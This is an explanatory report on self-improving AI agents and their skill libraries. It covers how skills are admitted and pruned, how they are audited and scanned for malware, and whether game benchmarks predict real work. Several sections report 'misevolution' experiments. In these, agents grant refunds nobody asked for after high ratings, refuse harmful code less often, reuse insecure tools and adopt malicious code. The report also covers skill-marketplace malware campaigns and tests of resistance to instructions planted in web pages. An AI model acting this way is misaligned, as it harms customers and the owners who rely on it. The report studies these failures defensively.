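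The RIKA system treats observations and generalisations differently. If the agent inspects a database and sees that order amounts are in a particular column, RIKA adds the claim to its memory at once. If the agent infers from one task that pending orders never count as revenue, RIKA holds the claim back. Each later batch of tasks can add evidence for or against the claim, and the agent can use it only when the balance reaches three. RIKA drops a claim that stays below its threshold for three batches in a row. It then builds a new memory file from the accepted claims instead of repeatedly rewriting its own summaries.

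With each of four models, RIKA had the highest average score across six series of tasks, ahead of five other methods, including one that gave the model its raw past records. This limits the case for raw records, since some ways of extracting lessons do better on average. But RIKA came first in only 14 of the 24 combinations of model and task series. In one of the others, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 0.234 with RIKA and 0.518 with raw records.

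When Huang and Ma let every claim in immediately, the score on the database tasks fell from 0.281 to 0.225, which suggests that the waiting period was useful. RIKA doesn't need to repeat tasks or hold some back for testing, but it needs an environment that gives informative feedback and a language model to judge whether a new observation supports an old claim. If that model makes the same mistake three times, a false claim can still get in.

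### Repairs that need a reliable verifier

Other methods use task results to decide which skills to keep. Xiong and colleagues removed any record that the agent had retrieved several times with poor results. When they judged the results against the correct answers, accuracy rose from 38.9% to 42.7% on the hospital tasks and from 63.3% to 67.7% on network attacks. Some of the removed records were correct but misleading, because they described similar tasks that needed different answers. When a language model judged the results instead, the same rule lowered accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1% on network attacks and from 37.0% to 34.0% on driving. A poor verifier can therefore harm a library both by letting bad records in and by removing good ones.

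Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SELM*, keep two running scores for every skill. A model raises or lowers the confidence score by one when it reviews recent work. The utility score tracks how well the agent did on tasks that used the skill:

u ← (1 − α)u + αr

where u is the utility, r is the average result on the latest tasks that used the skill, and α is 0.4. If a skill with a utility of 0.8 suddenly fails every time, its score drops to 0.48 after one update and 0.29 after two. SELM retires a skill when its utility falls below a threshold or its confidence becomes negative, and it blocks the agent from adding another skill under the same name. Before it accepts any set of changes, it also tests the whole library on a separate set of tasks and rejects the changes unless the score improves.

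That separate test matters most. On SpreadsheetBench, a set of spreadsheet tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.5% with the full system, 50.4% without the block on retired skills, 46.3% without the utility score and 42.5% without the separate test. It scored 44.3% with no skills, so a library that changed without the test was no better than having no library, and possibly worse. A company would need its own tasks with known answers to run such a test.

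Hu and colleagues also followed one library as it changed. A small model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, began with five skills and scored 17.5% on the tasks used for checking. Adding five more skills doubled the library but didn't improve the score. In the next round, the model added two skills and marked down four, and the score rose to 30.0%, though one run isn't enough to show that pruning caused the rise. In total, the model added nine skills and retired three. The final library scored 36.4% on new tasks, compared with 30.0% with no skills.

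Utility scores can mislead, because a skill may appear useless when the agent uses it on difficult tasks, or useful when another skill is responsible for the success. Switching skills off at random, as suggested earlier for estimating savings, would give a fairer estimate of how much each skill helps.

*Skill-V* tests stored skills more directly. Each skill has a checklist of when it applies and what should be visible if the agent has followed it correctly. The system compares the checklist result for each run with the task's real outcome. A checklist is probably too lenient if it passes a run that failed the task, and too strict if it fails a run that succeeded. A model then proposes a revision, and the system applies both the old and new checklists to stored runs. It adopts the new checklist only if that version makes no more errors overall, fails no more successful runs, and is at least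 as accurate when successes and failures count equally.

Skill-V compared ways of updating a skill library on ALFWorld, using a 7-billion-parameter model. With a fixed library, the agent succeeded on 73.4% of tasks. The success rate fell to 68.8% when the agent added skills without revising old ones, and to 67.2% when it revised skills only after failures. It rose to 95.3% when the agent revised skills after both failures and successes. Without the test on past runs, the agent made 46 revisions, only 27 of which would have met the full standard, and succeeded on 75.0% of tasks. With the test, it made 10 revisions.

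These gaps overstate the library's contribution, because the model's weights were changing during the same training. In the earlier comparison, which held the trained model fixed, the improved library added 6.3 points. Still, the results suggest that an agent should revise its skills after unexpected successes as well as failures. An agent that learns only from failures may keep adding restrictions until its skills rule out methods that work.

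Skill-V tests revisions against stored runs, so it doesn't have to repeat old tasks. An office agent could do the same if its harness kept the inputs, actions and confirmed result of each job. The confirmed result is the hardest of these to get. If users rarely say whether a report was right, the owner could have someone check a small random sample of jobs and use only those to approve revisions. This would give the agent fewer chances to improve, but Skill-V needed only 10 accepted revisions.

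## Can people audit a growing library of executable skills?

Wang and colleagues describe Voyager's skills as interpretable, because each one is a short program that a person can read. A person can also run it on its own, compare it with its previous version, and delete it without affecting skills that don't call it.

Changes to a model's weights are harder to inspect and undo than changes to a skill library. Developers can test a retrained model and go back to a saved copy if it got worse, but they can't read what it learned or remove one lesson and keep the rest. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested the safety of learning through weights and through memory. After one model had trained itself on coding tasks it created, extra safety training raised its rate of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the rate before self-training. In a separate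 experiment, models gave unsafe answers when the agent's memory contained misleading records, and none when those records were absent. Deleting a record therefore works, unless the agent has already copied its lesson elsewhere.

But people don't necessarily read code just because they can. The published version of `craftWoodenPlanks` contains a flaw that anyone could find by reading it line by line. Wang and colleagues also don't report testing how well people can predict what a stored program will do.

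### Instructions that only a model can carry out

A reviewer can understand every sentence of a `SKILL.md` file and still not know which parts the agent will follow, because the effect of written instructions depends on how the model interprets them.

*Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing* (2026) measured how much skills change an agent's behaviour when it looks for faults in smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. It compared runs with and without skills on the same tasks. In six of seven agent configurations, the skills shifted the agent's reasoning or its sequence of actions by a statistically significant amount. This test can't show whether those changes were the ones the skills' writers wanted.

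The file also leaves out much of what a reviewer needs to know. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) identifies three weaknesses in the format. The format doesn't separate trusted instructions from other text, a user's single approval stays in force, and a skill can exceed the permissions it declares. ChatGPT plugins, which OpenAI shut down in 2024, were stricter because each could perform only the operations listed in a reviewed manifest.

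The third weakness makes it hard to judge whether a sandbox, the restricted environment in which a skill runs, is restrictive enough. If a skill never states what access it needs, neither a user nor a scanning program can compare that with the access it has. The same file can run in isolation through Anthropic's API and with all the user's privileges in Claude Code, though Claude Code now has isolation modes too. An audit therefore applies to a skill together with a particular model and harness, and the owner has to repeat at least part of it when either changes.

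### Harmless skills that are risky together

Suppose one skill summarises customer records and another posts updates to a public page. Neither contains a mistake and both could pass review, but an agent that uses them for the same request might publish private details.

To rule this out, a reviewer has to look at combinations of skills. A library of n skills contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 190 for 20 skills and 19,900 for 200. Chains of three or more skills add many more combinations.

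*SkillProbe* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) automates part of this work. The system compares what each skill can access according to its documentation with what it can access according to its code, and flags any mismatch. It then applies rules about which capabilities are dangerous in sequence, so it doesn't have to run every combination. The researchers audited 2,500 skills from ClawHub, a marketplace for users of the open-source agent OpenClaw. The high-risk skills all belonged to one connected network of possible chains, and over 90% of the most popular skills failed the audit.

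These links show possible data flows, not actual leaks. Common abilities such as reading files and using the network could be enough to link most of a library. If nearly every popular skill fails, the result gives a reviewer little help in deciding where to start. It may be easier to restrict what an agent can do during a task, for example by blocking public posts once it has opened customer records. That rule covers every pair of skills that would combine those two actions.

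### More files than reviewers

The best evidence on review capacity comes from ordinary programming. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer had told its engineers to double their output with AI. The study analysed 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes that colleagues can review before they are merged) from 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

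The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled. The typical change also grew from 35 lines to 61.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
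| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests that got a written human comment still rose, by a factor of about 1.7 if the shares apply to the same period as the growth in volume. That is close to the growth in the number of reviewers, and the median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout. The extra code was mostly approved without comment or got no human review.

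The company saw no obvious drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier work fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He et al. consider this evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but note that these measures don't capture defects, outages or code that is hard to maintain. The data also come from a single company with unlimited access to AI tools, and nobody has taken the same measurements for skills.

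In ContinualSkillBench, GPT-5.3-Codex wrote 205 skills over 500 tasks. At three commented reviews a month, one person would need more than five years to review them all. That overstates the problem, because the company's reviewers had other work and a two-page skill can be quick to read. But a company would have to set aside time for reviews and add a review step, since a new skill doesn't need a pull request.

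Public repositories show a similar pattern among the heaviest users of automation. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers AI projects from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and this rate held steady. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically 8.1 points lower, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a small number of prolific contributors probably caused it. Among accounts classed as fleet operators, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

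Adding AI reviewers may not reduce the burden on human reviewers. In a survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers said AI review helped with quality and speed, but those who used it did not report less difficulty keeping up. Overloaded teams may be the most likely to adopt these tools, which could hide a benefit. Some companies have stopped trying to keep up. For example, the software company StrongDM forbids human review of code in the instructions it gives its coding agents.

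### How scans of public skills reach such different rates

Automated scanners can check far more skills than people can, but the share of skills they flag ranges from almost half to fewer than one in 500.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills in the Wild*, scanned 31,132 skills from two public marketplaces in December 2025. They combined fixed rules for code with language-model classifiers and found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of skills. Their broad definition of "vulnerability" covers deliberate malware, careless code, and practices that might allow harm, such as asking for more permissions than the skill needs. Only 5.2% of skills had a pattern in the most severe category.

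Skills that included scripts had 2.12 times the odds of being vulnerable, but the ratio of probabilities is smaller. If 25% of the instruction-only skills were vulnerable, for example, about 41% of the skills with scripts would be, or about 1.7 times the rate.

*SkillLite* (Ou, Deng et al., 2026) describes a different study, which examined 98,380 skills and confirmed from their behaviour that 157 (0.16%) were malicious. That rate is less than a hundredth of the rate in the first scan.

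The gap comes mostly from what the two studies counted. The first looked for anything that might allow harm, while the second required proof of malicious behaviour. The second count is probably too low, since a malicious skill may do nothing suspicious during a test. Mistakes by the first study's scanner don't explain the gap. On a hand-labelled sample, 86.7% of the skills it flagged had a real problem by the study's definition (its precision), and it found 82.5% of the problem skills (its recall). If those figures hold for all 31,132 skills, about 1,100 of the 8,126 flagged skills were fine and the scanner missed about 1,500 problem skills. These errors nearly cancel, and the corrected rate is about 27%.

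Marketplaces run their own scanners, and Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, collected their results.

| What counts as a hit | Share of skills |
|---|---|
| A warning from ClawHub's scanners | 46.8% |
| At least one vulnerability (Liu, Wang and colleagues) | 26.1% |
| A warning from scanners used by Skills.sh | 23.0% |
| A warning from SkillsDirectory's rules | 6.0% |
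| At least one high-severity pattern (Liu, Wang and colleagues) | 5.2% |
| Behaviour confirmed as malicious | 0.16% |

False alarms matter much more when scanning for malware, because malware is rare. Suppose a scanner catches 80% of malicious skills and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. Among 98,380 skills, 157 of them malicious, it would flag about 126 malicious skills and 4,911 harmless ones, so only 2.5% of its warnings would be correct.

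Holzbauer and colleagues tried to remove false alarms by examining each flagged skill's project. A skill that runs system commands looks suspicious alone but makes sense in a project for managing servers. They compared each skill's stated purpose with the project's code and documentation, and considered the project's age, activity and popularity. Of 2,887 pairs of a flagged skill and a repository, only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious.

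This doesn't mean that 0.52% of all skills are malicious, or that the other 2,872 combinations are safe. An honest project can contain careless code, and an attacker can write convincing documentation. A project can also keep its good reputation after its owner loses control of it. The same study found seven abandoned repositories that a stranger could take over, affecting 121 skills, one of which had more than 1,000 installations.

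Averages over many marketplaces can also hide a problem in one of them. Ou and colleagues cite a Cisco report that one campaign had planted more than 800 malicious skills on ClawHub, roughly a fifth of the skills there. A count of skills also doesn't show how many people install each one. Li, Wu and colleagues describe a credential-stealing campaign that reached more than 1.7 million installations in July 2026.

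These scans mostly cover skills that people publish for others, so they provide little evidence about a library that an agent writes for itself. Such an agent usually has no reason to plant malware, but it can write careless code or ask for too much access. The broad definition of vulnerability is therefore more relevant, although the 26.1% rate may not apply to its library.

Companies can use existing scanning tools on their own skill libraries. SkillLite runs on small models that a company can keep on its own machines, so the company doesn't have to send private code elsewhere. It uses fixed rules to extract a skill's sensitive operations, then has a model compare them with the skill's stated purpose. On real skills with confirmed malicious behaviour, it took about 19 seconds per skill and scored 0.807 out of 1 on F1, which combines precision and recall. It scored 0.905 and 0.966 on two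 other benchmarks.

### When ordinary experience makes an agent less safe

Shao and colleagues call it "misevolution" when a self-improving agent drifts towards harmful behaviour without anyone attacking it. In one experiment, a coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds fixing software issues and wrote down strategies that had worked. The researchers then asked it for harmful code. It refused 54.4% of these requests with the strategies in its input, down from 99.4% before the experiment, and it produced the harmful code for 20.6% of them, up from 0.6%.

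The strategies came from ordinary bug fixing, so a reviewer might have found nothing wrong with them. However, the experiment compared having the strategies with having no memory, so unrelated coding advice might also have made the agent more willing to write whatever it was asked for. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decision raised the refusal rate to 66.9%.

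A second experiment tested what agents do when their past records reward the wrong behaviour. The researchers wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In one, customers had given high ratings after getting refunds, and the agent then offered a refund nobody had asked for. Seven leading models behaved unsafely in 71.8% of cases on average, and in 51.4% with the same kind of reminder.

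*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated this test on 11 newer models. The table shows the average across these models, each tested on ten cases per field.

| Field | Unsafe without memory | Unsafe with misleading memory | Unsafe with memory and a reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 48% | 81% | 54% |
| Customer service | 1% | 89% | 80% |
| Medicine | 0% | 64% | 55% |
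| Finance | 1% | 32% | 24% |

The averages combine very different results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe answers in any condition, while GPT-5.2's rate of unsafe answers in customer service rose from 0% to 100% and stayed there with the reminder. The same laboratory ran the replication, with some of the original researchers, and used another language model to judge the answers. The replication shows that the problem persists in newer models, but an independent group might measure different rates.

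Both tests used records that people had written to be misleading, so the tests measure how agents respond to a bad history, not how often they build one. Shao and colleagues also ran 100 simulated customer conversations with Qwen2.5-72B to see whether an agent would build a bad history naturally. The agent behaved consistently until about round 60, when its rate of unsafe answers jumped after it had granted one unreasonable refund and received a high rating. This was a single simulation with ten test questions, but it suggests that a few records can change an agent's behaviour.

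Reading the records would be a poor way to catch this, because each one could be accurate. The customer did get a refund and leave a high rating. The harm comes from the rule the agent infers from the records. Shao and colleagues noticed the change by asking the agent the same ten questions every ten rounds. An owner could do the same with questions about refunds, discounts or confidential data.

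### Tools that are safe until the agent reuses them

Stored tools can cause similar problems. Shao and colleagues tested eight models on 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless and gave the agent a chance to write a tool. The second was similar, but security mattered. On average, the agents behaved unsafely in 65.5% of the second tasks.

In 34.5% of cases, the stored tool was insecure. In another 31.0%, the tool was sound, but the agent used it without a check that the new task needed. So even a perfect review of the stored code would have prevented only about half of the failures. One agent wrote a tool to remove personal details from customer data, using a fixed list that included names and phone numbers. It later used the tool on medical data and left in ages and postcodes, which can help identify a patient.

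In the replication, the rate for reused tools ranged from 24% to 56% and averaged 43%. For the ten models tested with a safety reminder, the rate fell from 43% to 35%, a drop of about two tasks in 25.

It isn't clear how much of this risk comes from having a library. Neither experiment included an agent that wrote new code for the second task, and that code might have been just as insecure. Liu, Yu and colleagues report a rate of zero before the agents started to store tools, but their measure counts only failures that involve a stored tool, so an agent with no stored tools would always score zero.

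Agents were worse at judging other people's code. When Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects and asked six models to turn the projects into tools, the best model refused only 7.3% of the time. Refusals rose to about 69% for two models when they were told to assess the project first. Among newer models, a similar reminder cut the rate of unsafe adoption from 95% to 3% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 86% to 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but left it above 80% for three others. A company that lets its agent collect skills from the internet needs to test the model it uses.

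Self-modification doesn't always make agents less safe. Liu, Yu and colleagues let OpenClaw agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They then gave four models the core instruction file that one agent had rewritten and ran 30 tests of whether the models resisted instructions hidden in web pages. All four did at least slightly better with the new file, and the weakest model's failure rate fell from 53% to 33%. The improvement may be due to the forum's many posts about security, and the researchers tested only one rewritten file.

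The same agents saved what they learned in six places: the current conversation, new notes, logs, program code, skill files and the core instructions. An auditor who reads only the skills folder would miss most of these.

### Comparing runs with and without a skill

Reading a skill doesn't show what it will do, so a reviewer can run the agent on the same task with and without the skill. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) automated this comparison in *Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills*. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on each of 49 software tasks, once with a skill written for that task and once without it.

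Their program sorts each run into phases such as implementing, testing and debugging. It matches similar steps in the two runs and records where they differ, for example when only the agent with the skill creates a particular file. Fixed rules then label the differences with five patterns:

- The skill supplies a step that the agent would have left out.
- The skill prompts the agent to handle an easily missed case.
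- The skill leads to extra work with the same result.
- The agent copies a detail from the skill that doesn't fit the project.
- The agent adds something that the task didn't ask for.

The skills raised the average share of tests passed by only 0.3 percentage points. That share had little room to rise, since on 37 of the tasks the agent already passed at least 90% of the tests without a skill. The program still found 696 differences and assigned 522 pattern labels, and the runs with skills used 1.9 times as many tokens. On ten tasks of medium difficulty, skills added 3.6 points, and the runs used 2.8 times as many tokens. An owner who looked only at pass rates would have missed the extra tokens and any unrequested files.

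The number 522 isn't a count of effects that the skills caused, because Zhou, Liu and colleagues ran each condition only once, and even two runs without a skill would differ. They call their comparison descriptive, not causal. Some labels are more convincing than others. If a version number appears in both the skill and the agent's code, doesn't fit the project and is missing from the run without the skill, the skill is the likely source, whereas an extra round of testing could easily be due to chance.

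The method also missed the most damaging case, where none of its harmful labels applied. The skill led the agent to stop too early, and the published averages imply that the share of tests it passed fell by roughly 18 points or more. This was the only task where the share fell. A reviewer should therefore use the traces together with test results, and run the agent several times in each condition to see how much its results vary when nothing has changed.

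*SelfEvoSkill* (2026) describes a way to revise skills when no score is available, by running a task with and without the skill from the same starting files. If only the run with the skill meets one of the task's stated requirements, that is evidence that the skill helped. If both runs behave the same way, there is no such evidence. This suits office work, where a request often states what the result must contain but nobody marks it afterwards. However, each comparison requires running the task twice, and if the task sends an email or makes a payment, at least one of the runs has to happen in a copy of the system.

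### What an auditable library would record

Badhe and Tiwari (2026), in *Agent Skill Security*, define a skill as

S = (M, W, P, T, V)

where M is the description that agents search, W is the procedure, P is the permissions it needs, T is the tools it calls, and V is its origin and version history. An ordinary `SKILL.md` file covers M and W, and much of the rest is optional or missing. An owner would also want to know which tests the skill has passed and which jobs have used it. The record for an invented skill that writes a monthly sales report might look like this:

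| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Origin | Written by the agent after the February report; model and harness versions noted |
| Tests passed | 14 of 14 old reports reproduced; one includes refunds |
| Permissions | Read the sales database; write to one folder; no network access |
| Versions | Version 3, which changed the currency conversion; versions 1 and 2 kept |
| Uses | 22 reports; 4 other skills call it |

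If someone finds an error in the currency conversion, the last two rows show which reports used the faulty version and which other skills to check.

Each field helps only if it is reliable. The harness should fill in the origin, versions and uses automatically, because an agent that writes its own log can leave things out. It should also enforce the permissions, so that the sales skill cannot reach the network even after an update. A digital signature can prove that a file hasn't changed since its writer signed it, but Badhe and Tiwari point out that such checks can't show whether the description matches what the skill makes an agent do. The abandoned repositories show that a web address isn't enough to establish origin, so the record needs a fingerprint of the exact files that someone reviewed.

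The evidence that such measures work is uneven. Skill-V improved its library by testing new versions against stored runs. Looking at a skill's source project removed nearly all scanner warnings but didn't prove that the skills were safe. Shao and colleagues suggest scanning each new tool before storing it and having a model check it again on reuse. This would address both kinds of tool failure they found, but they didn't test it. None of these studies measured whether people find more faulty skills with full records. A company could test that by planting known faults in a copy of its library and timing how long reviewers take to find them with and without the records.

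When there are more skills than anyone can read, records also help an owner decide which to review. A person could approve every skill that can spend money, contact customers or change shared data, as well as any skill that many others call. Automated tests and occasional spot checks could cover the rest. A skill that gains a new permission would need a person's approval, even if only one line had changed.

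## Are open-ended games a good proxy for real work?

Experiments in Minecraft cost far less than trials in an office, so a company deciding whether to give its agent a skill library would like to rely on them. People who call games a good proxy for real work may mean that game scores rank models in the same order as real tasks do, that training on games makes a model better at other tasks, or that agent designs that outperform others in games also do so at work. Evidence for one of these claims is only weak evidence for the others. The company needs evidence for the third, because a skill library is part of an agent's design.

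### Do games and real tasks rank models in the same order?

*Game2Real-Bench* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models that accept pictures as well as text. The test had 1,000 questions about toy games, such as how many blocks are in a stack or which face of a cube ends up on top after a series of rolls, and 400 about real images and videos, including some about the steps in assembling IKEA furniture. The models' scores on the two sets had a Pearson correlation of 0.935, where 1 is a perfect positive linear relation and 0 is no linear relation. The correlation between their rankings on the two sets was also 0.935.

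The wide range of models inflates these figures. They ran from a 2-billion-parameter model to leading commercial systems, and their scores on the game questions ranged from 8% to 74%. Over a range like that, almost any two tests of reasoning will correlate, because the weakest models come last on both. In the same way, shoe size predicts reading ability in a group of children aged five to fifteen. A buyer usually chooses between models of similar ability. Among the seven models with the highest overall scores, the correlation calculated from the published results is only about 0.66.

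The two best models show how games can mislead such a buyer.

| Ability | GPT-5.6 Sol, games | Gemini 3.1 Pro, games | GPT-5.6 Sol, real images | Gemini 3.1 Pro, real images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained perception | 53.9% | 36.0% | 57.0% | 66.0% |
| Spatial reasoning | 69.8% | 59.0% | 49.0% | 55.0% |
| Constraint reasoning | 81.3% | 56.7% | 63.9% | 51.1% |
| Sequential planning | 81.4% | 75.2% | 68.0% | 73.0% |

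GPT-5.6 Sol led on all four game scores but trailed on three of the four real-world ones. Each real-world score seems to be based on about 100 questions, so any one of those gaps could be due to chance. Still, GPT-5.6 Sol led by 15 points over all the game questions but averaged 59.5% on the real images, below Gemini's 61.3%. The ranking also depends on model settings. With extended reasoning turned off, GPT-5.6 Sol's overall score fell from 69.8% to 28.3%, which would move it from first place to ninth.

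These were single questions about pictures, with no actions or consequences, so the correlation is not evidence about agents. *AI GAMESTORE* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested models on playing games. It used a language model, with people checking the results, to build simplified versions of 100 popular phone and computer games. Seven models then played each game for two minutes of game time. Their ranking had a correlation of 0.94 with their ranking on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a general measure of model ability. The Pearson correlation between the scores was 0.81.

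Ying and colleagues call this evidence preliminary because it covers only seven models. The differences among the top six were not statistically significant, so the models' ranking on the games is also uncertain. The researchers also compared particular abilities with related benchmarks. The weakest of the six correlations was for working out a game's hidden rules by playing it, which is probably the ability an agent needs most in an unfamiliar workplace. That correlation was 0.66, which is too low to rule out chance with only seven models.

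The Artificial Analysis index is also a set of benchmarks, so the comparison is between games and other tests and doesn't measure real work. The games were also hardly open-ended. Ying and colleagues chose games that people could play within a few minutes and that produced a numerical score, whereas Minecraft has no set goal and a project in it can take hours. Games can separate weak models from strong ones, but these two studies can't show that open-ended games predict which of two good agents will do better work.

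### Does learning from games carry over?

Liu, Feng and colleagues also gave four models one solved game question before each question about a real image. Accuracy on constraint reasoning, where an answer must satisfy several rules at once, rose by an average of 4.9 points. Accuracy on fine-grained perception fell for all four models, also by an average of 4.9 points. Overall accuracy dropped by 1.3 points.

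Most of the gain in constraint reasoning came from one model, Qwen3.5-9B, which rose from 24.3% to 39.9%. The other three gained about 1.3 points on average. Qwen3.5-9B had started below the 4-billion-parameter model in the same family, which scored 28.9%, so the example may have fixed a problem specific to Qwen3.5-9B, such as how it formatted its answers. This was also a weak test of learning, because the example was a randomly chosen question with only its final answer.

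Training on games has improved results mainly on mathematics and other questions with known answers. *Play to Generalize* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on simple arcade games such as Snake. The model improved on two benchmarks that combine pictures with mathematics or general knowledge, and training on two games worked better than training on either alone. *Stratagem* (2026) likewise found that training on several games was best on six of nine benchmarks. One of the larger gains was 6.7 points on the 30 problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, or about two more correct answers.

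The reason for such gains is often unclear. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), models trained on games improved by 21.8% on algebra even though they had learned the games poorly. Models trained on algorithmic tasks improved by 29.1%. The game-trained models may have learned something general, such as how to reason for longer or how to present an answer.

*SPIRAL* (2025) looked for reasoning habits that might explain the transfer from two-player games to mathematics. Working through cases one at a time was about equally common in games (72%) and mathematics (71%), while calculating expected values was much more common in games (78%) than in mathematics (28%). A language model made this comparison, using a prompt that treated any pattern found in both domains as evidence of transfer. But a model can work through cases in mathematics without having played a game, so the overlap alone doesn't show that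 it learned anything from the games.

Results are more mixed on tasks where an agent has to act. *Orak* (2025) trained models on records of play from 12 video games. Some then did better in WebShop, the simulated online shop, but a model with 1 billion parameters showed no gain on any task outside games. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) trained agents in one environment and tested them in others, where most improved. However, training 7-billion-parameter models on BabyAI, a grid world where the agent follows simple instructions, lowered their WebShop score from 28.59 to 10.25 because they had trouble using the shop's valid actions. Agents trained on TextCraft, a text version of Minecraft's crafting system, also struggled to generalise. Even transfer between two grid puzzles can be hard, as *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (2025) found when it trained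 an agent on Sokoban and tested it on FrozenLake.

These training experiments all changed the model's weights. The programs in a skill library, by contrast, are specific to the environment where the agent wrote them, so one that smelts iron in a game can't help with accounting. The practice of writing, testing and reusing skills might still carry over to real work, since it is part of the agent's design.

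### Does a design that wins in games also win at work?

Game scores can correlate perfectly with work scores even when a skill library that helps in the game hurts at work. Suppose three models score 20, 40 and 60 in a game and 15, 30 and 45 at work. With a skill library, they score 30, 50 and 70 in the game and 13, 28 and 43 at work. The correlation is exactly 1 both with and without the library, yet the library adds ten points to every game score and takes two points off every work score. To learn whether a design that helps in games also helps at work, researchers have to measure its effect in both settings.

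*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to such a comparison. It studies agents that revise their own harness, including its prompts, tools and memory. A model reads a summary of an earlier attempt, changes the harness and tries again. The main alternative kept the harness fixed and let the agent learn directly from its previous attempt. Both methods had the same budget, which matters because revising a harness always involves extra attempts.

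The work-like tasks came from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a repaired version of the 89 command-line tasks. The games included ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games without instructions. The Terminal-Bench figures are averages over three models, and the last column gives the relative change from revising the harness separately for each task.

| Tasks | Fixed harness | Revised harness | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
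| Terminal-Bench 2.1, agent judges its own work | 69.3% | 71.8% | +4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, agent sees test results | 87.1% | 85.6% | −2% |
| EdgeBench games | | | +11% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | | | +80% |

The same idea helped a great deal in one set of games, modestly in another, and hardly at all on command-line work. Some of the difference comes from the starting scores. An agent that already passes 69.3% of tasks can raise its score by at most 44%. But the Terminal-Bench results are far below that limit. When the agent had to judge its own work, the best method, making five independent attempts and letting the model pick one, scored 72.3%.

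Wang, Zhu and colleagues also tested a version that revised one harness for the whole set of tasks. This is more like building a skill library, because the changes are meant to be reusable. Without test results, this version scored 67.4%, slightly below the 68.2% for a single attempt with the original harness.

Games such as ARC-AGI-3 may suit harness revision because they are hard, have unfamiliar rules and give detailed feedback. Some jobs have those features too. An agent learning to use a company's unusual booking system, with a colleague correcting each mistake, may face a task more like ARC-AGI-3 than a routine command-line task. Whether a task is a game may therefore matter less than how familiar it is and how much feedback the agent gets.

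Gains can also shrink from one game to another. In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026), models revised their harness using five ARC-AGI-3 games and then played 20 others. The average gain was 8.4 points on the first five games and 2.8 points on the other 20, and the score fell on seven of those 20. Results varied so much between games that the 2.8-point average is barely distinguishable from zero. If a design loses most of its advantage on new games of the same kind, a company has little reason to expect the full advantage on its own work.

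### One model, two harnesses, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 also shows how much a game score can depend on the software around the model. Its games are turn-based puzzles on a grid of coloured squares, and the player has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal. The score measures how efficiently an agent uses its moves compared with human players.

In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the model, 62.7% and 99.9%. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, had tested the model with two harnesses. Its Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations instead of losing them.

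The two headline scores also came from runs with different reasoning-effort settings. At the "high" setting, the model scored 54.8% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, so the harness made a larger difference than the headline scores suggest. With reasoning effort set to "none", the model still scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter. The 99.9% run also cost less than the 62.7% run, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

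OpenAI had already found a similar effect with an older model. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after each move and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. The model scored 38.3% when its reasoning was kept and long conversations were condensed. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but it also uses these settings in its products, so the higher score may be a better guide to how the model behaves there.

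A harness can also change which model looks best. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li et al., 2026) lists newer results in which Claude Fable 5.2 scores 79.3% at high effort in the Standard harness and GPT-6 Astra scores 54.8%. In the Provider Adapter, GPT-6 Astra is slightly ahead, with just under 100% against Claude Fable 5.2's 97.7%. Comparing scores across harnesses is even more misleading. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own earlier coverage, set GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, even though the lower score came from the Standard harness and the higher one did not.

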